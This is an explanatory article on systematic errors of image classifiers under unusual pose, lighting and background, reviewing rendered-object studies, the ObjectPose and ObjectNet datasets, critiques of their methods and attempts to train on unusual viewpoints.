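# Why deep-learning vision systems fail under changes in pose, lighting and background, and how failure-mode datasets catalogue the errors

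## Image classifiers, nuisance factors and what counts as a systematic error

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns the name of the object in it. Most classifiers of the past decade are deep neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic with settings tuned on labelled examples. They identify objects in ordinary photographs with high accuracy, but a classifier that recognises a chair can get the same chair wrong when it is tipped over, lit from a different direction or moved onto a lawn. Pose (the position and orientation of an object relative to the camera), lighting and background are nuisance factors, meaning properties of an image that can change without changing the correct label.

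Since about 2018 researchers have studied these errors by rendering objects in odd positions and photographing them in odd places. They have also compiled failure-mode datasets, which are test sets with images labelled for the factors or causes associated with a model's mistakes. For example, ImageNet-X has such labels for 62,000 photographs.

### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. Many networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the input is a list of 150,528 numbers. The network is a function that turns this list into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. The function often has tens or hundreds of millions of adjustable settings, called parameters. During training, a program feeds in a labelled photograph, compares the scores with the correct label, and shifts every parameter slightly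 in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. Nothing in this procedure refers to objects or three-dimensional space. If the trained network gives the same answer for an upright chair and an overturned one, that is because the examples and the network's structure happened to produce parameters that give this result.

The examples usually come from ImageNet, a photograph collection that became the standard benchmark through a yearly competition starting in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers chose 1,000 classes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, and collected candidate pictures from Flickr and other search engines. Each picture got one label, which paid crowd workers checked. *From ImageNet to Image Classification*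 (2020) reports that the workers looked at grids of candidates and picked out every image that contained an object of the class. They were told to ignore clutter and occlusion, and were not asked about the object's pose or the lighting.

The usual version of ImageNet has 1,281,167 training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, which researchers keep out of training and use for scoring. The main score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is the correct one. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), top-1 accuracy rose steadily from 2013 to 2020 and then levelled off.

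A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so a filter responds to its pattern wherever the pattern lies. Between layers, it pools neighbouring responses, for example by averaging them, and keeps only some of the positions, so later layers cover larger regions in less spatial detail. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which instead cuts the image into square patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-pixel image becomes a sequence of 196 patches, and every layer can combine information from all of them at once. A transformer has to learn from data nearly all of what the convolutional design builds in, namely that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a shifted pattern is still the same pattern. In the paper's experiments, the transformer fell a few points behind convolutional networks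 of similar size when trained on ImageNet alone, but matched or beat them after training on 14 million to 300 million images.

Supervised training uses labels, while self-supervised training takes its target from the images themselves, for instance by hiding part of a picture and having the network fill it in. A self-supervised network computes features (the numbers from its last internal layer) but no class scores, so researchers attach a new final layer. In linear evaluation, they freeze the network and train only that layer, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features. In fine-tuning, they continue training all the parameters, usually on a smaller labelled dataset. Linear evaluation measures the features as self-supervised training left them, whereas fine-tuning may change them. A claim that some kind of training makes networks robust can therefore hold under one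 method and fail under the other.

### How a photograph depends on pose, light and setting

One can write the making of a photograph as a function:

image = g(object, pose, lighting, background, camera)

The correct label depends only on the object, the first argument of g. A graphics program uses g to compute an image from all five arguments, while a classifier has to infer the object from the image without knowing the other four.

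A small change in one of those four can alter nearly every pixel on an object. Suppose a mug with a printed pattern is 200 pixels wide in a photograph and is turned 10 degrees about its upright axis. A point in the middle of the front moves sideways by 100 × sin 10°, or about 17 pixels, so nearly every pixel on the mug now records a different spot of the pattern. One strip of the surface comes into view and another disappears. On a box, the faces would also meet the lamp at new angles and change in brightness. A plain white ball would look the same after the turn, but most objects would not. Compared pixel by pixel, two photographs of one mug in different poses can differ more than photographs of two different mugs in the same pose.

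LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004), in *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, tested how well classifiers recognise objects from raw pixels. They painted 50 toys from five classes, such as trucks and four-legged animals, the same green and photographed them on a turntable. Using 9 camera elevations, 36 turntable angles, 6 lightings and 2 cameras, they produced 194,400 images and named the collection NORB. A classifier that only weighted the pixels was wrong on 30.2% of images showing toys absent from training against plain backgrounds. Looking up the most similar training image gave an error rate of 18.4%, and a small convolutional network gave 6.6%.

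The direction of a turn also matters. Rotation within the image plane is like turning a printed photograph on a table. The pixels move but keep their values, and turning the print back restores the original. This corresponds to roll (tipping sideways) about the camera's line of sight, though only approximately if the lamp and the room stay put while the object rolls. Yaw (turning left or right) and pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) are rotations in depth, which hide some surfaces and reveal others. Rearranging the pixels in a side view of a car cannot produce its underside. For NORB, LeCun and colleagues needed a turntable and a swivelling camera arm to vary the view in depth, but added rotation in the image plane afterwards in software. Anyone can add in-plane rotation to an existing training set with little effort, whereas rotation in depth requires new photographs or a three-dimensional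 model.

### Invariance, distribution shift and systematic error

A classifier is invariant to pose if changing the pose, with the other arguments of g fixed, never changes its answer. Invariance to lighting or background is defined the same way. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, distinguish full from partial invariance, though only for shifted images. A fully invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, while a partially invariant one does so only for patterns that were in the training set or resemble something in it. An ordinary test set cannot show which kind of invariance a system has, because its photographs resemble the training photographs.

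The distribution of a photograph collection is how often each combination of object, pose, lighting and background turns up in it. Most objects have a canonical view, the pose and setting in which people usually photograph them. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution the training images come from and the one that a classifier's later images come from. Small shifts are common, even within a single dataset. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) notes that ImageNet's training photographs come from several search engines and its validation photographs almost entirely from Flickr. A shift causes errors when a classifier relies on a cue that changes with it, such as grass as a sign of cows. Such a cue is called a shortcut.

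An error is systematic if the error rate depends on a describable property of the images, so that someone who knows the property can predict where the model will do badly on new images. Errors unrelated to any such property count as random here.

Suppose a classifier correctly names 340 of 400 chairs (85%) when they are upright, but only 220 of the same 400 (55%) when they lie on their sides. The accuracy gap, meaning accuracy under usual conditions minus accuracy when a factor is changed, is 30 percentage points. If position made no difference, chance would typically produce a gap of about 3 points in samples of this size, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If one chair in twenty lies on its side in an everyday test set, overall accuracy on chairs is 0.95 × 85 + 0.05 × 55 = 83.5%, only 1.5 points below the figure for upright chairs, so a benchmark score can stay high despite a large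 systematic error.

Real gaps can be wider than this invented one. *Deep Nets* (Yuille and Liu, 2018), an opinion paper on the strengths and limits of neural networks in vision, describes a test in which a detector had to find a sofa in a computer-generated room. The detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed objects and false alarms, ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the viewpoint, and was mostly low when the camera looked down steeply. The test used only one sofa and one detector, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

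### Why 1.28 million photographs leave most combinations out

A coarse grid is enough to show the problem. Yaw in steps of 30 degrees takes 12 values and roll another 12. Pitch from 60 degrees below level to 60 above takes 5, which makes 720 poses. Allow 10 kinds of lighting and 50 kinds of background:

1,000 classes × 720 poses × 10 lightings × 50 backgrounds = 360,000,000 combinations

ImageNet's training photographs could fill at most 0.36% of this grid, even if no two shared a combination, and the grid uses only one chair to represent all chairs. NORB provides a way to check whether such a grid is excessive. It has 1,944 views of each toy, covering every combination of 9 elevations, 36 angles and 6 lightings. Photographing one object from each ImageNet class this way would take 1.94 million photographs, more than the whole training set, without any variation in background. NORB's elevations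 also run only from 30 to 70 degrees above the horizontal, so no toy appears from below.

Yuille and Liu calculate that a simple program that renders one object needs about 13 parameters for camera, lighting, texture and so on, and that 1,000 values for each would give 10^39 different images. They conclude that datasets may never be large enough to train or test current networks on the full variety of real scenes.

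The count alone does not support that conclusion. Many of the combinations are nearly identical, and some rarely occur in real life. A network that had learned how pose and lighting affect objects in general would not need an example of each combination. People evidently do not need one either, since Yuille and Liu estimate that a person sees only about 10^9 images a year. But there are too many combinations for a training set to contain most of them, so a network must generalise to classify those correctly.

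### What researchers expected before 2018

Many researchers expected networks to generalise in this way, partly because of their architecture, in which pooling would absorb small distortions. In the 1980s Kunihiko Fukushima designed the neocognitron, a forerunner of today's convolutional networks, and wrote that its final response did not change when a pattern shifted position or changed slightly in shape or size. In *Invariant Recognition*, a 2005 talk that drew on the NORB experiments, LeCun, Chopra and colleagues went further, concluding that a simple network can learn "full invariance to viewpoint and illumination". Their main test used new toys but the same angles and lightings as in training, so the evidence covered new objects in familiar views.

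The other reason to expect invariance was the training data. *Digging Deep into the layers of CNNs* (2015) states that training on a large collection with arbitrary viewpoints and lighting helps a network become invariant to both, and *3D Pose Regression using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) describes a network trained to classify ImageNet as "designed to be invariant" to pose. Experiments also supported this view. In *What Do Deep CNNs Learn About Objects?*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2015) trained object detectors on the features of AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. When they removed all front views or all side views from the detectors' training photographs, average precision on a test set with both views fell by less than 2 points. But AlexNet had already trained on ImageNet, where front and side views of common objects are plentiful, so its features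 could link those two familiar views without being useful for an unfamiliar one.

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to tell which of twelve well-known image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Some of this reflected the collections' different aims, since some favoured whole scenes and others single objects. So they repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five collections, and the classifier still reached 61% against a chance level of 20%. The collections differed in the cars they contained and the angles they showed: Caltech-101 had mostly side views, and ImageNet had a relatively large share of racing cars. When they trained car classifiers on one collection, average precision fell from 53.4% on that collection to 27.5% on the others. They partly blamed capture bias,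 photographers' tendency to take pictures of an object in similar ways. Their classifiers predated the deep networks that took over a year later, so one could still hope that better networks and more photographs would solve the problem.

In 2018 Azulay and Weiss tested the oldest and most modest expectation of image classifiers, that shifting an image should not change the answer. They moved ImageNet photographs by a single pixel, a change no person can see, and counted how often a network's top answer changed. When they first shrank the photograph and set it in a black frame, the rate went as high as 30%. Convolution does not prevent this because the networks discard positions between layers. A detector that responds only when a feature is exactly at its centre can therefore detect it at an even pixel and miss it at the next odd one. Data augmentation, which alters training images (here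 by random cropping) so that a model learns to ignore the alteration, had not prevented it either. ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are nearly all centred close-ups of the face, and a network can fit them perfectly while being invariant only for such close-ups. The networks were almost perfectly stable on validation photographs that closely resembled training images. On the least typical ones, a one-pixel shift changed the answer nearly 30% of the time, even with no black frame and the same kind of cropping as in training.

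## Rendered objects in unusual poses, 2018 to 2022

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested ImageNet photographs rotated by up to 30 degrees within the image plane and shifted by up to about a tenth of their width and height. The convolutional network ResNet-50 classified 76% of the unaltered photographs correctly, and 63% after a random rotation and shift. When the researchers tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on every photograph and counted it as correct only if the network was right each time, accuracy fell to 31%. The drop was even larger when they set each photograph on a black canvas that kept all of it in view, so cropping at the edges does not explain it.

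Adding randomly rotated and shifted copies to the training photographs raised the worst-case figure only to 33%. Drawing ten random alterations of each training photograph and training on the one with the largest error raised it to 53%. The figure reached 56% when the network also classified several altered copies of each test photograph and returned the most common answer.

Azulay and Weiss examined networks that blur a layer's output before discarding some of its positions. The blur should keep a feature from disappearing between the positions that remain, and these networks were somewhat more stable. But a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time for photographs that had been shrunk and placed in a frame, because the operations after each blur can bring sharp detail back. A network that discarded no positions was perfectly stable on tiny images, but would need too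 much computation for full-size photographs.

The problem persisted in networks developed after 2018. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two models trained on very large image collections. They moved the crop of each test photograph by one pixel and used each model's features to find the most similar of 1,300 photographs from the same class. For about 40% of test photographs, at least one such move changed the match. The predicted class was much more stable, staying the same under every one-pixel move for 93% of photographs with DINOv2 and 85% with OpenCLIP. Using a fixed rule to choose the crop reduced the 40% to about 5%, but lowered accuracy by one or two points.

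All these changes leave the same side of the object in view. To test rotation in depth systematically, researchers turned to three-dimensional models.

### Searching for a pose that fails

For *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues bought about 100 three-dimensional models and kept the 30 best, each matching a different ImageNet class. Twenty were vehicles, such as a school bus and a fire engine, and ten were other things found in or near a street, such as a traffic light and a park bench. The researchers rendered each model on a plain grey background and fed the images to Inception-v3, a convolutional network with 77.45% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet.

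Six numbers set the pose: the yaw, pitch and roll angles, and the object's position from left to right, from top to bottom and in depth. A model is a mesh of triangles, and the program moves each corner v of the mesh to

v′ = R_yaw R_pitch R_roll v + T

where the three R's are rotation matrices and T is the shift in position. If w stands for the six numbers and everything else in the scene stays fixed, the search is for the pose

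w* = arg max f_t(render(w))

Here t is a wrong class picked in advance, and f_t is the network's probability for it. A pose hits its target when t has the highest probability of any class.

The researchers compared three ways of searching. Random search tries random poses and keeps the best. Their version first tried ten poses at each of 30 depths, then concentrated on the two most promising depths. The finite-difference method estimates the slope, which is how fast the target's probability changes with each pose parameter. It changes one parameter by a tiny amount in each direction, renders both pictures and compares the target's probability in them. After doing this for every parameter, it moves the pose a small step in the direction that favours the target, and it repeats all this 100 times. The third method uses a differentiable renderer, which computes the slope directly and doesn't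 need the extra pictures. In an ordinary renderer, a pixel's colour jumps when the edge of an object crosses it, so calculus gives no usable slope. A differentiable renderer replaces the jump with a gradual change.

The targets were the 50 wrong labels that had come up most often for each object in earlier random sampling. The median share of attempts that hit the target was 78% for random search, 92% for finite differences and 32% for the differentiable renderer, whose gradients were noisy. The renderer's lighting and meshes also differed slightly, so its 32% is not strictly comparable. Engstrom and colleagues had less success with gradients when they rotated and shifted images in two dimensions. Following the gradient only reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 63%, while taking the worst of ten random tries reduced it to 48%. Both groups found that the error rises and falls many times across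 the range of poses, so a gradient search can get stuck at a local maximum. Alcorn and colleagues started their gradient search from the best pose that random search had found, which probably explains why it did better.

### From 83% to 3%

To check that the network could recognise the models, the researchers rendered each one upright from 12 directions at three distances. Inception-v3 named 83.23% of these pictures correctly. They then sampled three million random poses per object, split equally among three lighting conditions. For the median object, the network named 3.09% of the pictures correctly.

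They also took poses that the network had classified correctly and changed one parameter at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The table gives medians across the objects.

| Parameter changed | New values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Left–right position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Up–down position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Depth | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
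| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

The small angles show that the correct poses lie in small patches, with errors close by. But the starting poses came from the random sample, so many of them may have been odd poses that the network only just got right. An upright bus does not usually become unrecognisable after a turn of 10 degrees, or the network could not have scored 83% on the common views.

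The wrong answers covered 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, although one wrong answer among 90 million pictures was enough for a label to count. Wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.7 still covered 797 labels, and the median object received 240 of these. The network's confidence was usually lower when it was wrong, with a typical value of 0.21 compared with 0.41 for correct answers.

The researchers then took 1,350 poses per object that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence and tested other networks on the same images. AlexNet misclassified a median of 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 99.4%. YOLOv3, a detector that locates and names objects, failed on 75.5%, although it was trained on a different photograph collection.

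When networks of such different designs fail on the same pictures, the cause is probably something they share. The obvious candidate is their training photographs, which seldom show a bus on its roof. The AlexNet figure is weak evidence of a shared cause, because AlexNet also failed on 99.67% of randomly drawn poses. It would have failed on nearly all of these pictures even if its errors were unrelated to Inception-v3's. YOLOv3 is a better test because it succeeded more often. It was right on 81% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently classified correctly, but on only 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had got wrong. ResNet-50 also gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 on 27.7% of the pictures, far more than unrelated guesses among 1,000 labels would produce.

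Alcorn and colleagues offered two explanations, which can both be true. The training photographs omit unusual poses, and the networks are fragile even on poses close to those they trained on. To check for missing poses, they took some of the failed pictures and searched the 1,300 or so training photographs of the same class for the five most similar to each. None of the photographs looked like the failed picture. But they searched using AlexNet's features, and AlexNet handles such poses badly, so the search could have missed a matching photograph.

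### How far to trust the 3%

The drop from 83% to 3% has other causes besides rotation. Random sampling gave every pose the same weight, whereas people seldom photograph a fire engine from below. The camera was 4, 6 or 8 units from the object for the common views, but in the main test the depth ranged over 28 units, so only about one picture in seven could fall between 4 and 8 units. At the far end, an object covers less than a tenth of the area it covers at 8 units. Only the object's centre had to be in the frame, so part of a nearby object could be cut off. The background was also different, white for the common views and grey for the random poses.

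Some of the pictures may not contain enough information to identify the correct class. Eight objects scored below 1%, all of them vehicles, including the jeep (0.29%), the moving van and the minivan. ImageNet has separate classes for many kinds of car and van, which look similar from underneath. The umbrella, which resembles little else, scored 49.88%. Fine distinctions between vehicles can't fully explain the failures, because YOLOv3 has a single label for cars and still recognised only 4% of the police van's failed poses.

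The researchers also repeated the random sampling with five balls, which look much the same from every side. The error rate was 4% or 5% for three footballs. It was nearly half for a volleyball and a ping-pong ball, but many of the wrong labels were close, such as golf ball. So the network can still recognise an object that is distant, cropped or on a bare background if rotation barely changes how it looks, at least when its pattern is as distinctive as a football's. The evidence from the 30 main objects is more mixed, because in the one-parameter test a new depth caused errors about as often as a new pitch or roll.

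Renders also differ from photographs, so these failures might not occur with real objects. The researchers made 56 renders that each copied the object, pose and background of a real photograph, and Inception-v3 gave both versions the same label in 71% of the pairs. They also collected 150 photographs from the internet that the network had misclassified, and rendered the same poses. The network also misclassified 98.3% of the renders whose source photographs looked unlike ImageNet's. The researchers then filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from strange angles, and found that the network misclassified some of the footage. These tests are good evidence that the failures occur with real objects, but they don't show how often, because the researchers looked for photographs and angles that cause them. The 3% figure comes from an artificial range of poses, so one can't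 use it to estimate how a classifier would perform on a street.

### Thirty-eight networks

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, removed most of these complications. They placed each of 17 objects in the middle of the picture at a fixed distance, against two backgrounds that suited it and a plain grey one. They then rotated it about one axis at a time in steps of 2 degrees. The resulting dataset, ObjectPose, has 27,540 images. They used pictures within 10 degrees of upright as the comparison, and left out rotations that produce ordinary views, such as rotating a truck that stays on its wheels.

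All 38 networks they tested did worse on the turned objects. The accuracy gap ranged from 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and averaged 29.5. The researchers probably widened it a little for some networks by keeping only objects that ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when upright.

Accuracy was lowest at 90 degrees. A likely reason is that a truck tipped by 90 degrees shows its roof or underside, while at 180 degrees its familiar outline returns upside down. Rotating an object within the image plane, which hides none of its visible surfaces, was only slightly easier for most networks, so much of the loss in accuracy comes from the unfamiliar orientation itself. When the background rotated with the object, most of the weaker networks did even worse, while the best ones improved. Abbas and Deny think the upright background had been helping the weaker networks.

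The architecture and the type of training made little difference, but the amount of training data mattered a lot. Networks that had trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs did worst, and those with 14 million did better. The smallest gap belonged to Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which had trained on 300 million. This fits the idea that smaller collections lack unusual poses, although nobody counted the poses in the larger ones. Data alone was not enough, either:

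- A smaller network with the same training method and the same 300 million photographs did no better than many networks with 14 million.
- Networks with 3.6 billion photographs did not beat the leader. Their data augmentation consisted of crops and flips, while the leader's included rotated and slanted copies.
- CLIP, a vision-language model that had trained on 400 million captioned images, lagged behind. Unlike the others with very large training sets, it had no fine-tuning on ImageNet.

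These were ready-made networks that differed in several respects at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

Some of the leading model's mistakes were excusable ones that a person might also make, such as calling a hammerhead shark a tiger shark when its head was out of sight. But the model also mistook a cannon for a harp and a tank for a shield. The researchers had no human scores for comparison, but later studies provided them.

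In further experiments, turning objects about all three axes at once lowered accuracy by another 6 to 16.5 points, and shrinking them as well widened the gap to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks, the chance of being right on a small, turned object was the product of the chances for a small object and for a turned one. A network that is right on 60% of turned objects and 50% of small ones would be right on about 30% of objects that are both. This rule may help explain the 3% that Alcorn and colleagues reported, since they varied rotation, distance and position together.

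The effect was smaller on photographs. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 frames from CO3D, a collection of videos filmed by people walking round everyday objects. Accuracy was on average 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2, a set of ordinary photographs made to resemble ImageNet. But walking round an object changes little except its yaw, and Inception-v3 had also handled such views in 2018.

All of these scores come from networks released between 2012 and 2022, so they do not show how often a 2026 model fails on a rotated object.

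### Training on unusual views

Networks may fail on unusual poses because their training photographs lack them, so Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on ImageNet plus 1,300 misclassified poses of each of their 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. But the network had mostly learned to recognise those particular objects, and its error rate on seven new objects from the same classes fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%.

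The design of the experiment made this likely, because each class had only one 3D model and the researchers put the renders into 30 extra classes of their own. The network could use the grey background to tell renders from photographs, and then needed only a few colours or textures to tell the 30 objects apart. The researchers suspected this, and thought that using many more 3D models might give a better result.

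*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used ten 3D models for each of 100 classes, nine for training and one for testing. The method searches for camera positions from which the network does badly, trains the network on pictures from those positions mixed with ordinary photographs, and repeats both steps. It looks for a range of bad positions for each object, because a network trained on too narrow a set learns to handle only those. The network tends to fail from similar directions on objects of the same class, so the method also reuses one object's bad positions for others in its class.

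Training on views found by search raised accuracy on the worst views of the held-out objects from 8.98% to 59.61% for ResNet-50 and from 29.10% to 83.13% for a vision transformer, while accuracy on ImageNet photographs barely changed. Training on random views raised accuracy on the worst views to 33.52% and 67.34%, so variety alone accounted for roughly half of ResNet-50's gain and 70% of the transformer's. With enough 3D models per class, training on unusual views carries over to new objects of that class. The camera always stayed above the object, however, so the result does not extend to overturned buses.

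It also carried over poorly to photographs. ResNet-50's accuracy rose only from 35.92% to 37.39% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in varied positions, and from 38.82% to 39.75% on video frames of real chairs. The gain was larger on MIRO, a collection of 120 objects shown from all sides, where accuracy rose from 57.41% to 65.86%.

The method was also slow, taking about 400 GPU hours for 1,000 objects, according to *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a method for CLIP that needs less computation. Ruan and colleagues assembled 4.6 million captioned pictures showing nearly 100,000 objects from many sides. Training finds the views of each object whose features differ most from the rest and moves those features closer to the others, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. Across three versions of CLIP, accuracy rose by an average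 of 9 to 10 points on test sets of unusual viewpoints, but fell by 0.2 to 2.6 points on test sets with other kinds of shift, such as sketches. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the test objects, because the training pictures included the 1,000 object models from the 2023 study, and one of the viewpoint test sets appears to consist of those models.

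## ObjectNet: photographs with rotation, viewpoint and background assigned at random

Alcorn and colleagues searched for photographs that cause errors, so their tests could not show how common such errors are. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) instead paid thousands of people to photograph household objects at home, and a program chose the room, the camera angle and the object's rotation at random. Networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet's.

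### What a control does

In an experiment, a control removes a rival explanation for the result. A classifier that names most teapots correctly may have learned what a teapot looks like, or it may be using the kitchen counter as a shortcut. Testing it on more photographs from the web can't distinguish these explanations, because most web photographs of teapots show them in kitchens. If the teapot's location is chosen at random, the room no longer predicts the label, and a classifier that relies on the room loses its advantage.

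Barbu and colleagues randomly assigned each photograph a background, a viewpoint and an object rotation. The background was a kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom. The camera was above the object, to its side or at 45 degrees. The object had one of 50 rotations spread over a sphere, which made 600 combinations in all. Turning a chair over differs from moving the camera because it also changes how the chair stands in the room. The researchers did not control lighting, but planned to do so in a later version, along with clutter and occlusion.

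### Taking the photographs

The workers came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A phone app offered each worker ten object names, and the worker picked one that was in the house. The app did not show a picture, because people might have looked for an object that resembled it. It drew a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and showed the box turning from its usual position to the required one. The box then stayed on the camera screen while the worker lined up the object with it. Workers could match the requested rotation to within about 20 degrees. They earned $10 an hour and took a minute and a half per object, so each photograph cost about 25 cents in wages.

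5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and the researchers threw out about 48% of them. The most common fault, in 23%, was photographing a screen, usually by a worker who did not have the object. Another 20% came from workplaces where many people used the same rooms, and about 10% showed the wrong kind of room, a face or private information. The checkers kept any photograph that did not clearly break the rules, because rejecting those they found hard to recognise would have made the test too easy. The final 50,000 photographs cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

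ObjectNet is only a test set, and its licence forbids using it to adjust a model's parameters. Every image has a red border one pixel wide so that researchers can spot ObjectNet photographs that have ended up in a training collection. Users remove the border before testing.

The randomisation was imperfect. The labels record the rotations the app requested. The actual rotations are less evenly spread and still depend on the object's class, because a plate, for example, is easier to lay flat than to balance on its rim. Some objects also appear in a person's hand more often than others, which a classifier can use as a clue to their class. Every object had to be movable and safe to handle indoors, which excluded the buses and fire engines used in the rendered tests.

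### The drop, and how much of it cropping recovers

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. They compared scores on the same classes in both collections, so the choice of classes does not explain the drop. Newer networks did better on both, but the gap between the two scores stayed about as wide, and giving each network five guesses did not narrow it. ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, was right on 29% of the ObjectNet photographs overall, but its results varied greatly by class. It recognised 60% to 80% of plungers, safety pins and drills, but fewer than 5% of French presses, pitchers and plates.

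Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the test gave whole scenes to networks built to name single objects. An ImageNet photograph usually shows one thing in close-up. If an ObjectNet photograph shows a mug among plates and bottles, a network may name a bottle and be marked wrong. Barbu and colleagues, however, had described their objects as centred, rarely hidden and often without much clutter. Borji thought the scenes were more cluttered than ImageNet's but had no object counts to support this.

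In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs from the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, then ran six networks on the crops. Accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than the figures published in 2019. It was 20 to 30 points higher than the same code scored on the uncropped photographs, because those scores were lower than the published ones. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

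Cropping removes the surroundings but also enlarges the object, because the crop fills the network's whole input. Part of the gain may come from this increase in size. Cropping may also help because networks trained on ImageNet have seen little clutter. To remove this mismatch between training and test images, Borji selected photographs of ten classes from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, then trained and tested one network on full photographs and another on crops. The crops still gave the better result, 78% against 66.9%, so unfamiliar clutter is probably not the whole reason.

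Adding 30 points to the best scores from 2019 still leaves at least 15 points of the drop, and Borji did not measure what causes them. Some photographs had wrong labels, and some classes were easy to confuse, such as bath towel and dishrag. In other pictures the light was dim or a hand covered much of the object. Such problems would lower the score of even a network that handled every pose perfectly. However, the comparison used cropped ObjectNet photographs and uncropped ImageNet ones. Cropping might raise ImageNet scores too, which would leave more than 15 points to explain.

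People do much better than the 2019 networks. In a preliminary test with seven annotators, Barbu and colleagues found human accuracy of about 95%. Most of the consistent mistakes were on unusual-looking objects and on views that hide an object's shape. But Borji points out that the annotators had a different task from the networks, because they had to say which objects were present in the scene. Someone who lists a table, a mug and a spatula is right if any of the three matches the label, while a classifier has to pick one. Borji also found many photographs that a person can recognise only after looking carefully. The 95% is good evidence that most of the objects are identifiable, but the difference between it and a network's score doesn't measure how much better people are at the same task.

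### Do room, viewpoint and rotation explain the drop?

Barbu and colleagues attributed the drop to the three properties they had randomised. For each class, they ranked the rooms from best to worst by ResNet-152's performance, then averaged the results at each rank across classes. They argued that these averages would be nearly equal if the properties made no difference. The gap between the best and worst averages was 15 points for background, 15 for viewpoint and 20 for rotation.

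That would be true with thousands of photographs per class. With a few dozen, some room will score highest in each class by luck alone, and ranking the rooms within each class puts all the lucky ones in the same group. Averaging over 113 classes does not cancel the luck, because the gap between the best and worst rooms in a class is never negative.

The following estimate of the size of this effect comes from neither paper. Borji's count gives 164 photographs per class, or about 41 per room. Suppose the room makes no difference and ResNet-152 has a 29% chance of being right on every photograph. The standard deviation of its accuracy in one room is then

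√(0.29 × 0.71 / 41) ≈ 0.071

or 7.1 points. The highest and lowest of four such figures differ on average by about 2.06 standard deviations, which is 14.6 points. Accuracy fluctuates less in very easy and very hard classes, and allowing for them brings the figure down to about 13. So chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 13 to 15 points between the best and worst rooms, and the published gap is 15.

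The background could still have an effect, because chance and real differences combine roughly by their squares. A real gap of 5 points would raise a chance gap of 14 to only √(14² + 5²), or about 15, so the published figure is compatible with either no effect or a modest one. The evidence for an effect of viewpoint is stronger. Each of the three viewpoints has about 55 photographs per class, which gives a chance gap of 9 or 10 points, so the reported 15 probably includes a real difference.

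The check does not work for rotation. With 50 rotations, each class has only about three photographs at each one, so the best rotation would nearly always score 100% and the worst 0%. The 20-point gap cannot come from ranking all 50 separately, so the researchers must have grouped or averaged the rotations in a way the paper does not describe. They do warn that some groups contain few images.

Neither Barbu and colleagues nor Borji corrected the gaps for chance. One could rank the rooms on half of each class's photographs and measure the gap on the other half, since chance differences in the first half would not carry over. One could also compare all the kitchen photographs with all the bedroom ones, where chance would account for only 1 or 2 points because each room has about 4,600 photographs. But that comparison would miss effects that differ between classes, for instance if toasters are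 easier to recognize in kitchens and pillows in bedrooms.

The 2019 paper also claims that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet's level when only the better-scoring conditions are kept. Selection weakens this claim too, because choosing conditions after seeing the scores raises accuracy even if the conditions have no real effect. Abbas and Deny provide stronger evidence that rotation matters, because they compared renders of the same objects upright and turned, without ranking conditions by score.

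Barbu and colleagues also argued that ObjectNet is not hard only because its cameras and homes look unfamiliar. If it were, a few examples should help a network adapt. They made a one-time exception to their licence and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet photographs of the shared classes. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with 8 photographs per class, to 45% with 16 and to 50% with 64. They noted that 8 photographs per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average across eleven other datasets.

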